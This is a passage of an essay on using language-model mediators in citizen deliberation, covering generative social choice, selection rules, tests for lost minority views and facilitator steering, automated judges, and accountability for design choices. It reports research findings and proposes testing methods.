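All these rules produce a single statement for the whole group. Fish and colleagues instead produce a set of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. They call the approach generative social choice because a model can write new options rather than having to choose from a fixed list.

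Suppose a process produces five statements for 100 people and assigns each statement to 20 of them. A group of 20 or more is then large enough to deserve a statement. Balanced justified representation guarantees that if every member of such a group would rate some possible statement at or above a given level, at least one member rates their assigned statement at or above that level. The other members may rate theirs lower.

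The process builds the set one statement at a time. It picks the statement and the group of the right size that make the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible, then sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest. If it were choosing two statements for the five residents, it would choose A for Persons 1, 2 and 3. For Persons 4 and 5 it would choose C, which they both rate 4, over B, which Person 5 rates 2. A model that could write new drafts might produce one they both like better.

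Fish and colleagues proved the guarantee on the assumption that the model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement and can always find the best statement for a given group out of all possible statements, but real models can't do either perfectly. GPT-4o was good at writing statements for a group but struggled to work out which people could agree, so the researchers used separate clustering software to form the groups.

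A later paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), calculates how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes errors. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points and drafting adds an error of δ, the guaranteed level of satisfaction falls by 2β + δ. With prediction errors of up to one point and perfect drafting, a group that could have had a statement capturing its views "excellently" might get one that captures them only "well", two steps lower on the scale Fish and colleagues used. GPT-4o's average error was close to one point, so its largest errors would weaken the guarantee further.

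The model also has to take in everyone's views to find the best statement, and in a large consultation these may not fit into one request. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model reads only a fraction of the participants' views at a time, no practical process can keep the guarantee for every possible pattern of opinion. But the patterns for which it fails are contrived. If people's views vary in a limited number of ways, random samples are enough, and the samples need not grow with the population.

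The researchers tried the process in August 2024 on abortion policy in the United States. One hundred people described their views, and the system produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated all five, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

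GPT-4o did nearly as well without this process, scoring 78 when the researchers simply gave it all the responses and asked for five statements. The process had a clearer advantage on the guarantee. The researchers looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other set. The largest such group had five members for the process's set and nine for the simple prompt's set. Breaking the guarantee would have taken a group of 20.

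For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend that people vote on the five statements alongside statements written by participants. The organisers would adopt the set only if no participant's statement revealed an overlooked group. They would then be relying on real votes instead of the model's predictions, but people would have more to read. Even if the five statements represented people's positions accurately, the council would still have to choose between them.

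### A rule written into a prompt

Designers can also skip the formula and tell a language model in words how to treat disagreement. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), includes a prompt with instructions to produce one consensus view and to be fair by summarising all the opinions and "respecting the decision of the majority".

The model must first label each opinion as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous, and then count the labels. If one label accounts for more than half the total, the model must write a one-paragraph statement that follows that label while drawing on everyone's arguments. In an example in the prompt, three of five people want more money for education. The statement supports the increase but adds measures to hold schools accountable, which addresses one of the opponents' concerns.

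This is majority rule again, but the majority decides before any draft is written, and there are no rival drafts to compare. Strength of feeling does not count, and the conditions people attach to their answers count for little, since "yes, for people on low wages" and "yes, for everyone" would probably get the same label.

Because the rule is in plain language, anyone can check it, and a check turns up mistakes. If two of four opinions agree, one disagrees and one is ambiguous, the prompt's instruction is to label the result "disagree". In another example in the prompt, removing a fifth opinion leaves one person agreeing, two disagreeing and one ambiguous. The example labels this "disagreement", but the written rule gives "ambiguous" because two out of four is not more than half.

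Nobody can tell from the prompt alone whether a model would follow the rule or the example. In a safer design, the model would suggest the labels, participants could correct them, and ordinary code would count them, because code would get the count right every time.

Changing the prompt may not be enough to change the rule, because Gudiño-Rosero also trained the model by rewarding statements that matched the majority's position. If a council rewrote the prompt to protect minorities, the model would still have been trained to favor the majority.

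### Whether any rule can do the job

In Palomo Hernández's view, changing the rule would not address the problem, because every method here still takes people's preferences as given. Palomo Hernández adds that deliberative democracy does not aim to maximise the preferences of the whole group or of any individual in it, which rules out both the average and the least-satisfied rule. Person 4 may have given Draft A a 1 because of a mistaken belief about what it would cost, which a neighbour might discover but no formula would reveal.

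Tessler and colleagues defend an explicit rule as "a transparent lever" that controls how much weight different perspectives get. Designers could, for instance, adjust the rule to give minorities a stronger voice. A human mediator also weighs people's views but often cannot say exactly how, and nobody can rerun the meeting with different weights.

This is a good argument for publishing the rule, but it does not answer Palomo Hernández's objection, because changing the rule only changes how the system combines the same fixed preferences. The rest of the process has to address that. For example, the residents could discuss the drafts before rating them, and the council could apply its rule to the new ratings. The rule is also less transparent than it sounds when the votes are predictions, since anyone can check the arithmetic but not why the model predicted that Person 3 would prefer one draft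 to another.

The council could also cheat if it can choose the rule after seeing the ratings. If it wants to subsidise every buyer, it can adopt Schulze, get Draft A and truthfully say that the majority preferred it. It should therefore publish the rule before contributions open. Once the ratings are in, it could run the other rules on them, which takes seconds, and tell residents whether any would have chosen a different statement.

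## Testing for lost views and steering

If a council publishes its selection rule in advance, residents can check how it chose among the drafts. They still can't see whether all the drafts left out the same objection, or whether the mediator influenced the group's decision. Testers look for both problems. A view is lost if a participant contributed it and the final text omits or misreports it. Steering is a change in the group's decision caused by the mediator rather than by the participants' reasons.

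### What satisfaction surveys miss

Organisers often ask participants whether they were happy with the process, but the answers may not reveal lost views or steering. People who like a statement have no reason to notice that someone else's objection is missing, and the objector's low rating barely changes the average. Bakker and colleagues secretly omitted some opinions and found that even the people left out may not show up in the results if the survey asks about the quality of the text and not about agreement. Members of a steered group may be satisfied because they never see what they would have decided without the mediator.

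Surveys can also miss improvements. In Córdova and colleagues' hiring task, AI facilitation helped groups agree on the best candidate, but participants with and without it gave similar answers about how well their group had shared information and weighed the options.

### Whether summaries lose unusual opinions

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise public opinion. They wrote ten questions and collected free-text answers from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 for each question. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The others were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping.

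To learn what people think of such summaries, the researchers had five models write 750 of them from samples of the answers. Another 4,500 people, who had not contributed to the summaries they rated, then each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5. They rated how well it reflected their perspective (which the researchers call representativeness), how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

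The researchers used most of the ratings to train a small language model to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used this automated judge to score the 18 models. It compared each summary with every opinion the summarising model had been given, and gave scores from 0 to 1, where a difference of 0.125 corresponds to one point on the original five-point scale.

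To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on the Trump administration's tariffs and 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways. The first used participants' own judgments of whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and the second used software to find answers unlike the rest. On tariffs, the software searched separately among people who expected good effects, expected bad effects or were neutral, and picked the most unusual tenth of each group.

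| Who counted as a minority | Question | How much lower their representativeness score was |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their view was unusual | Tariffs | Up to 0.08, depending on the model |
| People who said their view was unusual | AI in people's lives | About 0.02 |
| People whose answers software found unusual | Tariffs | 0.03 on average |
| People whose answers software found unusual | AI in people's lives | 0.04 on average |
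| People whose answers software found unusual | All ten original questions | 0.036 on average |
| People picked at random, for comparison | All ten original questions | 0.001 on average |

A gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale, and the largest gap is about 0.6 of a point. These gaps are modest, but their average across the ten questions hardly varied between models, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040. An organiser therefore could not have solved the problem by switching to another of the 18 models.

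The two definitions mostly picked out different people, and fewer than a tenth of those who met either one met both. People who felt they were in a minority often gave common answers hesitantly, for instance saying that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. The software picked out someone who thought tariffs helped restart conversations about race but did not feel unusual.

Neither definition covers the most familiar kind of minority, people on the less popular side of a question. If 60 of 300 residents oppose housing subsidies for the usual reasons, the software would treat them as typical opponents, and they may not think of themselves as unusual either. A council that wants to know whether its summary is fair to them has to define that group itself.

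Some of the gap may also come from the automated judge, if it is worse at recognising unusual opinions once a summary has paraphrased them. The comparison with randomly picked people shows that the gap is not a side effect of comparing a small group with a large one, but it doesn't rule out this problem with the judge, because those people's opinions were mostly ordinary.

Zhu and colleagues also warn in their abstract that summaries may depend on the order in which the model reads the opinions. But when they gave two models the first 500 opinions on each question and then all 1,000, an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) nevertheless cites their work as demonstrating that order matters.

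### Speakers left out and speakers misreported

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) found that order did matter. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, they had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, chosen because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Each model summarised each debate using four methods, once from an English transcript and once from a transcript in the original languages, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

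They distinguish two ways a summary can treat a group of speakers unfairly. A summary with inclusion bias tends to leave the group out, while one with hallucination bias tends to attribute to its members things they did not say. A council needs to know which bias it faces, because a resident whose objection is missing can point to the gap, but a misquoted resident may first have to persuade the council that the text is wrong.

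Standard ways of scoring summaries are bad at detecting either fault. The researchers show this with an invented debate about office spending, in which John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls the idea a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. BERTScore, a common measure that compares the meanings of words in two texts, gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions but only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase.

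The researchers therefore scored each speaker separately. A language model extracted the content about a given speaker from the summary alone, and BERTScore compared this text with the original speech. The summary had left the speaker out if little of the speech could be recovered, and had misrepresented the speaker if the recovered text contained things that were not in the speech. Three human experts checked the recovery step for 30 speakers and judged it accurate 96% of the time.

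Under this method, the score for the swapped positions fell to 0.50, but the score for the accurate paraphrase also fell, to 0.56. A low score may therefore mean only that the summary uses different words, and someone has to read the text to find out.

In the parliamentary debates, Cunningham and colleagues found three kinds of unequal treatment:

- Speakers in the middle of a debate generally did worst. Claude models represented early speakers most accurately, while two smaller models, Gemma3 and Phi-4, did better with late speakers and left out many in the middle altogether. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect.
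- Speakers of languages with less text online did worse than English speakers, even when the model worked from the official English translation. Some of their meaning may already have been lost in that translation.
- Left-of-centre parties did better in most models. The difference came mainly from inclusion, as the summaries contained more of what their members had said.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The simpler one, telling the model to give equal attention to all speakers, had no significant effect on its bias towards certain places in the debate. An organiser who adds this instruction to the prompt may wrongly believe it has reduced the bias.

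The other remedy broke the job into steps. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, including the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then combined the summaries, either directly or after grouping them by heading. This made speaking order matter much less, especially with the grouping step. In three of the five models, the version with grouping also represented the first speakers a little less accurately, so some of the improvement came from removing their advantage. The gaps between languages and parties remained.

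The two studies may have found different effects of order because their tasks differ. A parliamentary summary has to attribute long speeches to named people, so a skipped speech leaves an obvious gap. The American summaries combined short anonymous comments. If a model skips a comment in the middle of the list, someone near the beginning has often made the same point. The model matters too, since order caused GPT-5 little trouble even in parliamentary debates. Organisers can only find out whether order affects their consultation by testing it.

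### Facilitators that change the decision

Views can get lost in summaries, and a facilitator in a live discussion can also influence what people decide. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, the experiment in which groups of three divided real donations, measured how far members agreed and where their money went. Each group completed three rounds, dividing donations among a different three of the nine charities each time.

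In each round, members privately proposed a split, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately gave a final split. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence on the actual donations, so everyone had a reason to agree.

The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. Consensus did not differ significantly between them, but participants liked Gemini and GPT better than Claude. Those two also wrote over 500 words per discussion, compared with about 230 for Claude, and participants wrote slightly fewer messages when using them.

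The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies with having no facilitator. A summarising facilitator restated people's views and pointed out common themes. A principles-based facilitator stepped in when it found particular problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons. Both were instructed to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

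| Measure in the second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus during discussion (scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Messages from participants per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality between members (variance in number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
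| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The facilitators may have failed to increase consensus significantly because there was little room for improvement. In at least half of the discussions without a facilitator, all three members ended up giving exactly the same split.

But the facilitators changed where some of the money went. The largest shift was 5.5 percentage points away from the Global Fund for Women, and it affected the real payout. Someone who looked only at how well the groups agreed would have missed it.

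Judging from the transcripts, this could happen without the model having any view about the charities. Facilitators often repeated splits that participants had proposed, so one person's unusual proposal could become everyone's starting point because the facilitator had restated it in a neutral voice. In one discussion from the first study, Gemini combined members' preferences into a split of 50, 50 and 0.

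Some shifts of this kind may not be steering. The principles-based facilitator stepped in most often when a group had agreed too fast or without explaining why. If people then thought about their reasons and changed their minds, the new split was their own decision. The study can't separate the effect of this reflection from the effect of repeating someone's numbers, but repetition better explains the shifts under the summarising facilitator, which wasn't told to ask for reasons.

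The findings on steering and on the pattern of conversation were exploratory. The researchers had chosen the number of groups to detect changes in consensus, and they had not planned the analysis of individual charities. Comparing nine charities under two strategies makes 18 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% test by luck. A difference as large as the one for the Global Fund for Women would arise by luck less than 0.1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The result still needs repeating with new groups, and a five-minute chat between strangers is a poor guide to an assembly that meets for several weekends. Participants in a longer assembly might notice a facilitator's influence and correct for it, or the influence might build up.

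Many participants who preferred having a facilitator wrote that it made the discussion more inclusive, for example by making sure everyone was heard. The measurements don't support this. Members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, and each group wrote slightly less.

The survey doesn't really support it either, since participants' ratings of how heard they felt were almost the same in all three conditions. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion", but the evidence for the illusion comes from people explaining a preference after the fact. Message counts are also a crude measure of inclusion. A quiet member who makes one decisive point may have more influence than someone who writes ten messages, and a facilitator could get others to take up that point without changing the count.

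### AI agents as ordinary group members

AI can also influence a group without having any special role. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put AI agents into groups of 24 as ordinary players in a description game. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random and showed both the same abstract shape, made of triangles and other pieces. Each player wrote a sentence describing it, and the more similar the two sentences were, the more the pair earned. People knew the group might include AI agents but not how many.

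Over time, groups tended to settle on a common description. The researchers compared how similar the players' final sentences were with the similarity in an all-human group. Similarity was 8.0% higher with 3 agents out of 24, 23.1% lower with 8, 14.5% lower with 12, and slightly higher with 18.

Groups with 3 agents and groups with 18 reached about the same level of agreement, but on different descriptions. With few agents, the shared description included words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with many it consisted of terms such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the final description, even though they had come to use it.

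The agents' influence seems to have come from how alike they were. They all used the same model, so they started with similar sentences, and they changed their wording less than people did. People who wanted to match their partners had good reason to adopt the agents' wording. The same could happen on a platform such as Habermolt, where agents writing from memory often opened with the same phrase.

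The exact percentages deserve little weight. Only six of the experiment's 127 people played in the group with 18 agents, and judging by the numbers of players, the researchers apparently ran just one group for each mix of people and agents. Differences between mixes may therefore come from the particular groups. All the groups described the same shape, and all the agents came from one family of models. When the researchers repeated the 8-agent game with a weaker model from that family, the drop in similarity disappeared. Still, the experiment gives testers a good reason to examine what a group agreed on, because measuring how strongly it agreed would not have revealed the agents' influence.

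### Preparing a test

A council can test its own mediator before relying on it. The test should use contributions from real people, perhaps from a pilot with a few dozen residents. Simulated residents would be cheaper, but they may agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), AI agents replaced people who had discussed a problem with a right answer. During discussion, the share with the right answer rose from 11% to 33% among the people, but from 11% to 58% among agents using one DeepSeek model and to 85% among agents using another. A mediator that works well with agents like these might fail with residents.

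Before anyone runs the mediator, a human tester should read the contributions, or a large sample of them, and list the positions and reasons that a fair text would include. Reading the mediator's text first makes it harder to notice what is missing. The tester should also list the groups whose views matter most for the question, such as tenants or people with disabilities. For a group statement, the tester should mark which views it may reasonably omit. A summary should report a position that one person in ten holds, but a statement of common ground may not be able to adopt it.

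As with the selection rule, the council needs to decide in advance what counts as a failure. For instance, it might refuse to use a summary that omits any position held by more than 5% of residents. An outside tester would have less reason to be lenient than the company that built the system.

### Rerunning the same contributions

The easiest test is to rerun the mediator on the same contributions, changing one thing at a time. Testers should start by changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices of words. This shows how much the text varies by chance, which they need to know before they can interpret the effect of any other change.

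| What the tester changes | What a difference suggests | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The result depends partly on luck | A fault that occurs in every run |
| Order of contributions | Some people gain or lose from their place in the list | A view that the model omits wherever it appears |
| Wording of the prompt | The designer's choice of words affects the result | An assumption that all the prompts share |
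| Model | The result reflects the habits of one model | A fault that all the models share |

Suppose the residents' support for a work requirement appears in 18 of 20 summaries when the model reads the contributions in their original order, but in only 8 of 20 when it reads them in reverse. The order affects which views appear, so the council shouldn't publish any single summary as the residents' view. It could first summarise each contribution separately, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and then repeat the test.

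*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) ran a test of this kind, asking six language models to judge when a facilitator should step into an online discussion. The researchers repeated the task with five versions of the instructions, then five times with the same instructions. The judgments stayed broadly consistent, but some models, including a small one, may be more sensitive to the wording than others.

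Consistency doesn't prove the result is fair. All 18 models in the study by Zhu and colleagues represented unusual opinions less well, so comparing them with one another would have revealed little of this problem. A mediator can also give the same text every time because its designers have turned the randomness down.

In the experiments in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), several copies of a model discussed a decision among themselves. With little randomness, a slight initial bias became the whole group's view within one or two rounds. For example, agents choosing investments settled on heavily American portfolios. With more randomness, the groups were less likely to adopt the initial bias. Testers should therefore try more than one level of randomness, particularly if the mediator uses several AI agents.

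### Removing one group's contributions

To test whether a particular group had any influence, the tester removes all of the group's contributions, runs the mediator several more times and compares the texts. Reruns with those contributions left in can't show this. If the council removes everything tenants wrote and the summary stays the same, the tenants may not have affected it.

The tester should also remove the same number of people at random. Removing any 40 of 300 contributions will change the text a little, so removing the 40 tenants must change it more to show that the tenants made a distinct difference. Zhu and colleagues used randomly chosen people for the same reason.

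If homeowners made the same points as the tenants, the text could represent the tenants well even though removing the tenants' contributions leaves it unchanged. If the text does change, the mediator may still have got those contributions wrong. The choice of groups also matters, because removing all tenants at once could hide the fact that the mediator ignored tenants with disabilities.

A reading test covers some of these cases. Someone who has not seen the contributions reads the final text and writes down what each group on the list wanted and why. The tester then compares these notes with what each group's members wrote. This is the parliamentary method with a person in place of the software, and it can show whether a view is missing or distorted. It takes longer, though a record linking each sentence to its sources would speed it up. It suits summaries better than group statements,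 which often leave out who held which view. For group statements, the reader can look for each position without matching it to a group.

A council that publishes one statement also needs to know how that statement represents the minority's views. An average over many groups, like the minority weighting reported for the Habermas Machine, can't show this.

### Comparing with no mediator

Neither test so far can detect steering in a live discussion, because people would not say the same things if the discussion were repeated. To detect it, organisers need some groups to discuss the question without the mediator. They should assign the mediator to groups at random, or have every group discuss one question with it and another without it, in random order. They then compare what the groups decided as well as how far they agreed.

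Detecting a small effect takes many groups. If every group works both with and without the mediator, about 32 groups give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation measures how much the shift varies between groups. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 200. The charity researchers recruited enough people for about 265 groups in their second study, and 225 finished. A town council with a dozen discussion tables could detect only a very large effect, so it should not report a lack of significant differences as evidence that its mediator is neutral. The developer of a mediator that many councils use could afford a large enough trial.

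The result also depends on the task. In the charity study, everyone had the same information and groups mostly agreed anyway, so a facilitator had little to contribute. In the hiring task, each person held different facts. When the AI wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI. Organisers should therefore run the comparison on questions like those they plan to ask, including some on which residents disagree strongly.

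Confident speakers can steer a discussion that has no mediator, so an unmediated group isn't a neutral standard. If groups with and without a mediator reach different decisions, someone has to read the transcripts to see why. The transcripts would suggest better deliberation if several people took up a new argument, or steering if a number spread after the mediator repeated it.

For a system that drafts statements, the comparison needs another author, since otherwise there would be no second text to compare. Organisers could have a person write a statement from the same contributions and ask the participants to compare the two without knowing which is which. This shows which text people prefer, but it may not reveal a view that both authors missed.

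### Reporting the results

Testers should report outcomes, process and perceptions separately. Outcomes include how far the group agreed and what it decided, since the charity study found a change only in the decisions. Process covers who spoke, whose points others took up and which contributions reached the text. Perceptions are what participants say about fairness, being heard and whether they would use the mediator again.

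A single score would let a good result in one area hide a bad one in another. The facilitators in the charity study would have looked successful on a score that gave enough weight to participants' preferences. Organisers can also use separate figures to decide what to fix. Better feedback during the process may be enough if people feel unheard although the text contains their views, but the mediator itself needs to change if the text leaves out the views of people who feel heard.

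Some of these measures are easy to game once a developer knows about them. A facilitator could equalize participants' message counts by prompting quiet people until they type something. Reporting what those people contributed, and whether anyone responded, makes such gaming more obvious.

### Checking automated judges against people

Reading hundreds of texts takes a long time, so testers will want a language model to do some of the judging. Zhu and colleagues found that general-purpose models are poor at this. The models' ratings had a correlation below 0.4 with people's ratings on every measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

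The specially trained judge did better, with a correlation of about 0.48, and took a fraction of a second per opinion. But its scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. It can be useful for comparing two mediators over thousands of opinions, because many of its errors will cancel out, but it can't reliably determine whether the summary includes a particular resident's view.

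Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. Okawa had panels of six identical models compare answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After discussing the answers, each panel tended to favour those written by its own model. At low levels of randomness, this bias was stronger and the panels agreed less often with human judges. Mixing different models in a panel reduced the tendency to settle on a shared bias. A council that uses one company's model to write its summary should at least use a different model to check it.

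People should check a sample of the automated judgments that includes extra cases from minorities. If 5% of residents hold an unusual view, a random sample of 100 would contain only about five of them, too few to show whether the judge treats that group differently. The contributors are the best people to ask. The tester can ask them to mark the sentence that contains their main point, or to say that there isn't one, rather than ask whether they like the text. Some will be too generous and others too strict, so a second person should look at the doubtful cases. If the judge classifies a view as present but the people who hold it cannot find it, the council should treat the view as lost until someone has read the text and settled the question.

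## Assigning responsibility for the design choices

If a test shows that a statement leaves out a group's objection, the council can correct the text. The people who raised the objection may also want to know who was at fault, but everyone involved can truthfully say they made only part of the decision.

So many people contribute to what an organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) argues against blaming only the organisation, because that treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent. But blaming only the person at the top may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, or let that person "take responsibility" without facing any consequences.

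### Responsibility and accountability

Thompson applies two tests to each individual. A person meets the causal test if the outcome would not have happened without what they did or failed to do. They meet the volitional test if they acted knowingly and could have acted differently. Someone who meets both is responsible for part of the outcome, though not necessarily for all of it.

People in organisations tend to offer the same few excuses. One is that somebody else would have done the same thing. Thompson replies that if this excuses one person, it excuses everybody, and nobody is responsible. Another is ignorance, which fails if the person should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they didn't foresee the particular one. People also say they had no choice, but they usually mean that all their options were bad, and they are still responsible for the one they chose.

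A person can be responsible without having to answer to anyone. Accountability also requires a forum, which is the term *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) uses for a body, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor, to which the person or organisation (the actor) must explain itself. The consequences for the actor can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from a body other than the forum. An ombudsman, for instance, often cannot punish the actor but can give a parliament grounds to act.

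An AI mediator cannot be the actor in this accountability relationship. It can produce an explanation on request, but it has no obligation to give one and faces no consequences. Since a language model cannot vouch for what it writes, *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) assigns that responsibility jointly to the people who build the system and those who use and circulate its text. They should disclose that AI wrote the text and who introduced it, and be ready to respond when others dispute it.

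Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and participation. Publishing a prompt does not oblige any forum to examine it. Consulting residents gives them influence before a decision, whereas accountability mostly concerns what happens afterwards.

### What each party controls

The arrangements vary from one process to another, but the usual division of work looks like this.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know | Whom it usually answers to |
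|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the underlying model | Training, default behaviour and changes of version | The model's general faults, but perhaps not that a council is using it | Its owners, customers and regulators |
| Developer of the tool | The prompt, the number of drafts, the available selection rules and what participants see | How the tool behaves for many clients | The client, through a contract |
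| Commissioning body | The purpose, the question, the choice of tool and the use of the result | The local dispute and its own plans, but little about how the model works | Voters, auditors and courts if it is a public body |
| Organiser or facilitator | Recruitment, briefing, timetable and often the final review | What participants said and where they disagreed | The commissioning body, and sometimes a professional association |
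| Participants | Their contributions, ratings and approval | Their own views and the texts they see | Nobody, formally |

One organisation can have several of these roles. DeepMind trained the models for the Habermas Machine, built the tool, chose the questions and ran the experiments. But Tessler and colleagues note that someone could build a similar system from general chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude. The chatbot's supplier might then never hear of the consultation, and could say it didn't know about any particular statement. It would have less excuse for a general fault, such as the poorer representation of unusual opinions that Zhu and colleagues found in all 18 models they tested.

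The developer has much influence over the text but usually answers only to its client, who may be happy with a statement that leaves out an awkward objection. Residents can pressure the council, but they have no contract with the developer and probably don't know its name.

A council faces the opposite difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. It answers to several forums, each with its own standards. An auditor may ask whether the consultation was worth the money, and a court may ask whether it was lawful. Both could be satisfied even if no one had asked whether the prompt was fair to the minority.

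### Tracing one sentence

Suppose a council consults 200 residents about a £3 daily charge for driving into the town centre. In their written answers, 130 say they would accept a charge and 70 reject it. The published statement begins, "Residents accept a daily charge for driving into the town centre."

Council officials asked, "What would make a daily charge acceptable?" Opponents of the charge could answer only by rejecting the question. The officials could have asked whether there should be a charge at all, and the organiser could have pointed out the problem before inviting anyone.

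In its standard prompt, the developer told the model to write one paragraph giving the residents' shared position. In 13 of the 16 drafts, the model wrote that "residents accept" the charge. In the other three, it wrote that "most residents" did and gave the opponents' reasons. The developer could have told the model to report any disagreement, and the council could have asked to see the prompt. The supplier is less responsible for the "residents accept" wording, since the other three drafts show that its model could describe the disagreement.

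The tool chose the winning draft by majority rule by default, and the council kept that rule. The 130 supporters slightly preferred a draft that didn't mention the objections, so it beat its closest rival by 130 to 70. The developer could have offered a rule that required support from both sides, and the council could have asked for one. Either could also have excluded any draft that overstated the agreement in the answers.

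In the review, participants saw only the winning draft, and 124 of them approved it. The organiser knew this result but checked the text only for length and spelling, because the contract required a single statement by Friday. The organiser could have added the word "most" or sent the council a note about the 76 people who did not approve.

The head of consultation had the figures but approved the statement for publication without them. Adding "130 of the 200 people who took part" would have corrected the impression that everyone agreed, regardless of any earlier mistakes.

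Thompson's tests help to judge each party's excuse. The developer can say that the council was free to change the prompt, but a prompt that requires a shared position is likely to hide disagreement, and a company that builds such tools should know this. The organiser had a deadline but could still have written the note. The head of consultation has the weakest excuse, having had both the figures and the authority to add them.

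Thompson also recommends describing the outcome as precisely as possible. It is hard to name one person responsible for "a misleading consultation", but much easier to say who published a statement without the vote.

### Why the council should answer first

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body. It can call the most senior person to account, who then deals with subordinates internally. It can treat every member as answerable for everything the organisation did, which is rarely fair outside a small committee. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest method but requires the most investigation.

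For the town-centre charge, I think the council as a whole should answer to residents, then work out internally and with its contractors who did what. A resident should not have to find out who wrote the prompt before making a complaint. The council also chose to use the result, when it could have ignored the statement, run the process again or published the statement with the figures.

Monti would assign responsibility case by case, according to who played a decisive part in bringing an AI-written text into a discussion. By that standard, the council bears much of the responsibility. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) discusses the use of AI to moderate, summarise and rewrite citizens' contributions, and likewise argues that such powers require matching accountability.

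A small council that buys a finished product may have no way to inspect the model. That reasonably excuses the council for not understanding how the model works, but not for relying on it without a test. If the developer secretly changed the prompt after the test, the developer would bear most of the blame. The council would still have to correct its statement, because residents heard the claim from the council.

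### Whether companies should choose the values

Even if everyone in this chain could be held to account, someone would still have to decide which values to build into the mediator. Tasioulas (2022) objects in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that "corporate, bureaucratic, or political elites" now make such decisions for AI in general, with little democratic control. Tasioulas values participation partly because it may lead to better decisions, but also because it affirms that citizens are free and equal. Treating a political judgement as a matter for experts removes some of that affirmation. The objection covers bureaucrats as well as companies, so a council would not meet it by having its own officials choose the selection rule in private.

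Risse (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, compares AI with traffic infrastructure, which can connect people to work or cut them off from it, depending on the design. Risse thinks AI can strengthen democracy, but "only with the right efforts". Palomo Hernández explains that Risse therefore wants wide democratic debate about new technology, so that its design reflects the needs of everyone it affects, including people who never use it.

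Risse also recounts the history of the ballot paper, which shows what this can look like in practice. In the nineteenth-century United States, party leaders printed ballots listing their own candidates. Victoria, in Australia, passed a law in 1856 that required officials to print the ballots and allowed people to vote in secret. Massachusetts adopted the system in 1888, and by 1896 most Americans voted this way. Legislators had taken the design of the ballot away from the parties. Their design made it harder to buy votes, but it also made voting harder for people who could not read and had relied on party symbols.

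A council could do something similar by having its elected members choose the selection rule in a public meeting. They might choose one that unfairly favours the majority that elected them, but opponents would at least know whom to vote against. The council cannot decide how a supplier trains its model; that would take action by a larger body.

Palomo Hernández is more suspicious of companies, and suggests that publishing work on the Habermas Machine serves as marketing for Google, whose parent company owns DeepMind. If AI looks useful to democracy, the public may see less need to regulate it. The article gives no direct evidence of this motive. Its better argument comes from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and applies to well-meaning companies too. Coeckelbergh holds that responsible AI cannot depend on designers' good faith, and that public policy should push companies to build technology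 that benefits democracy.

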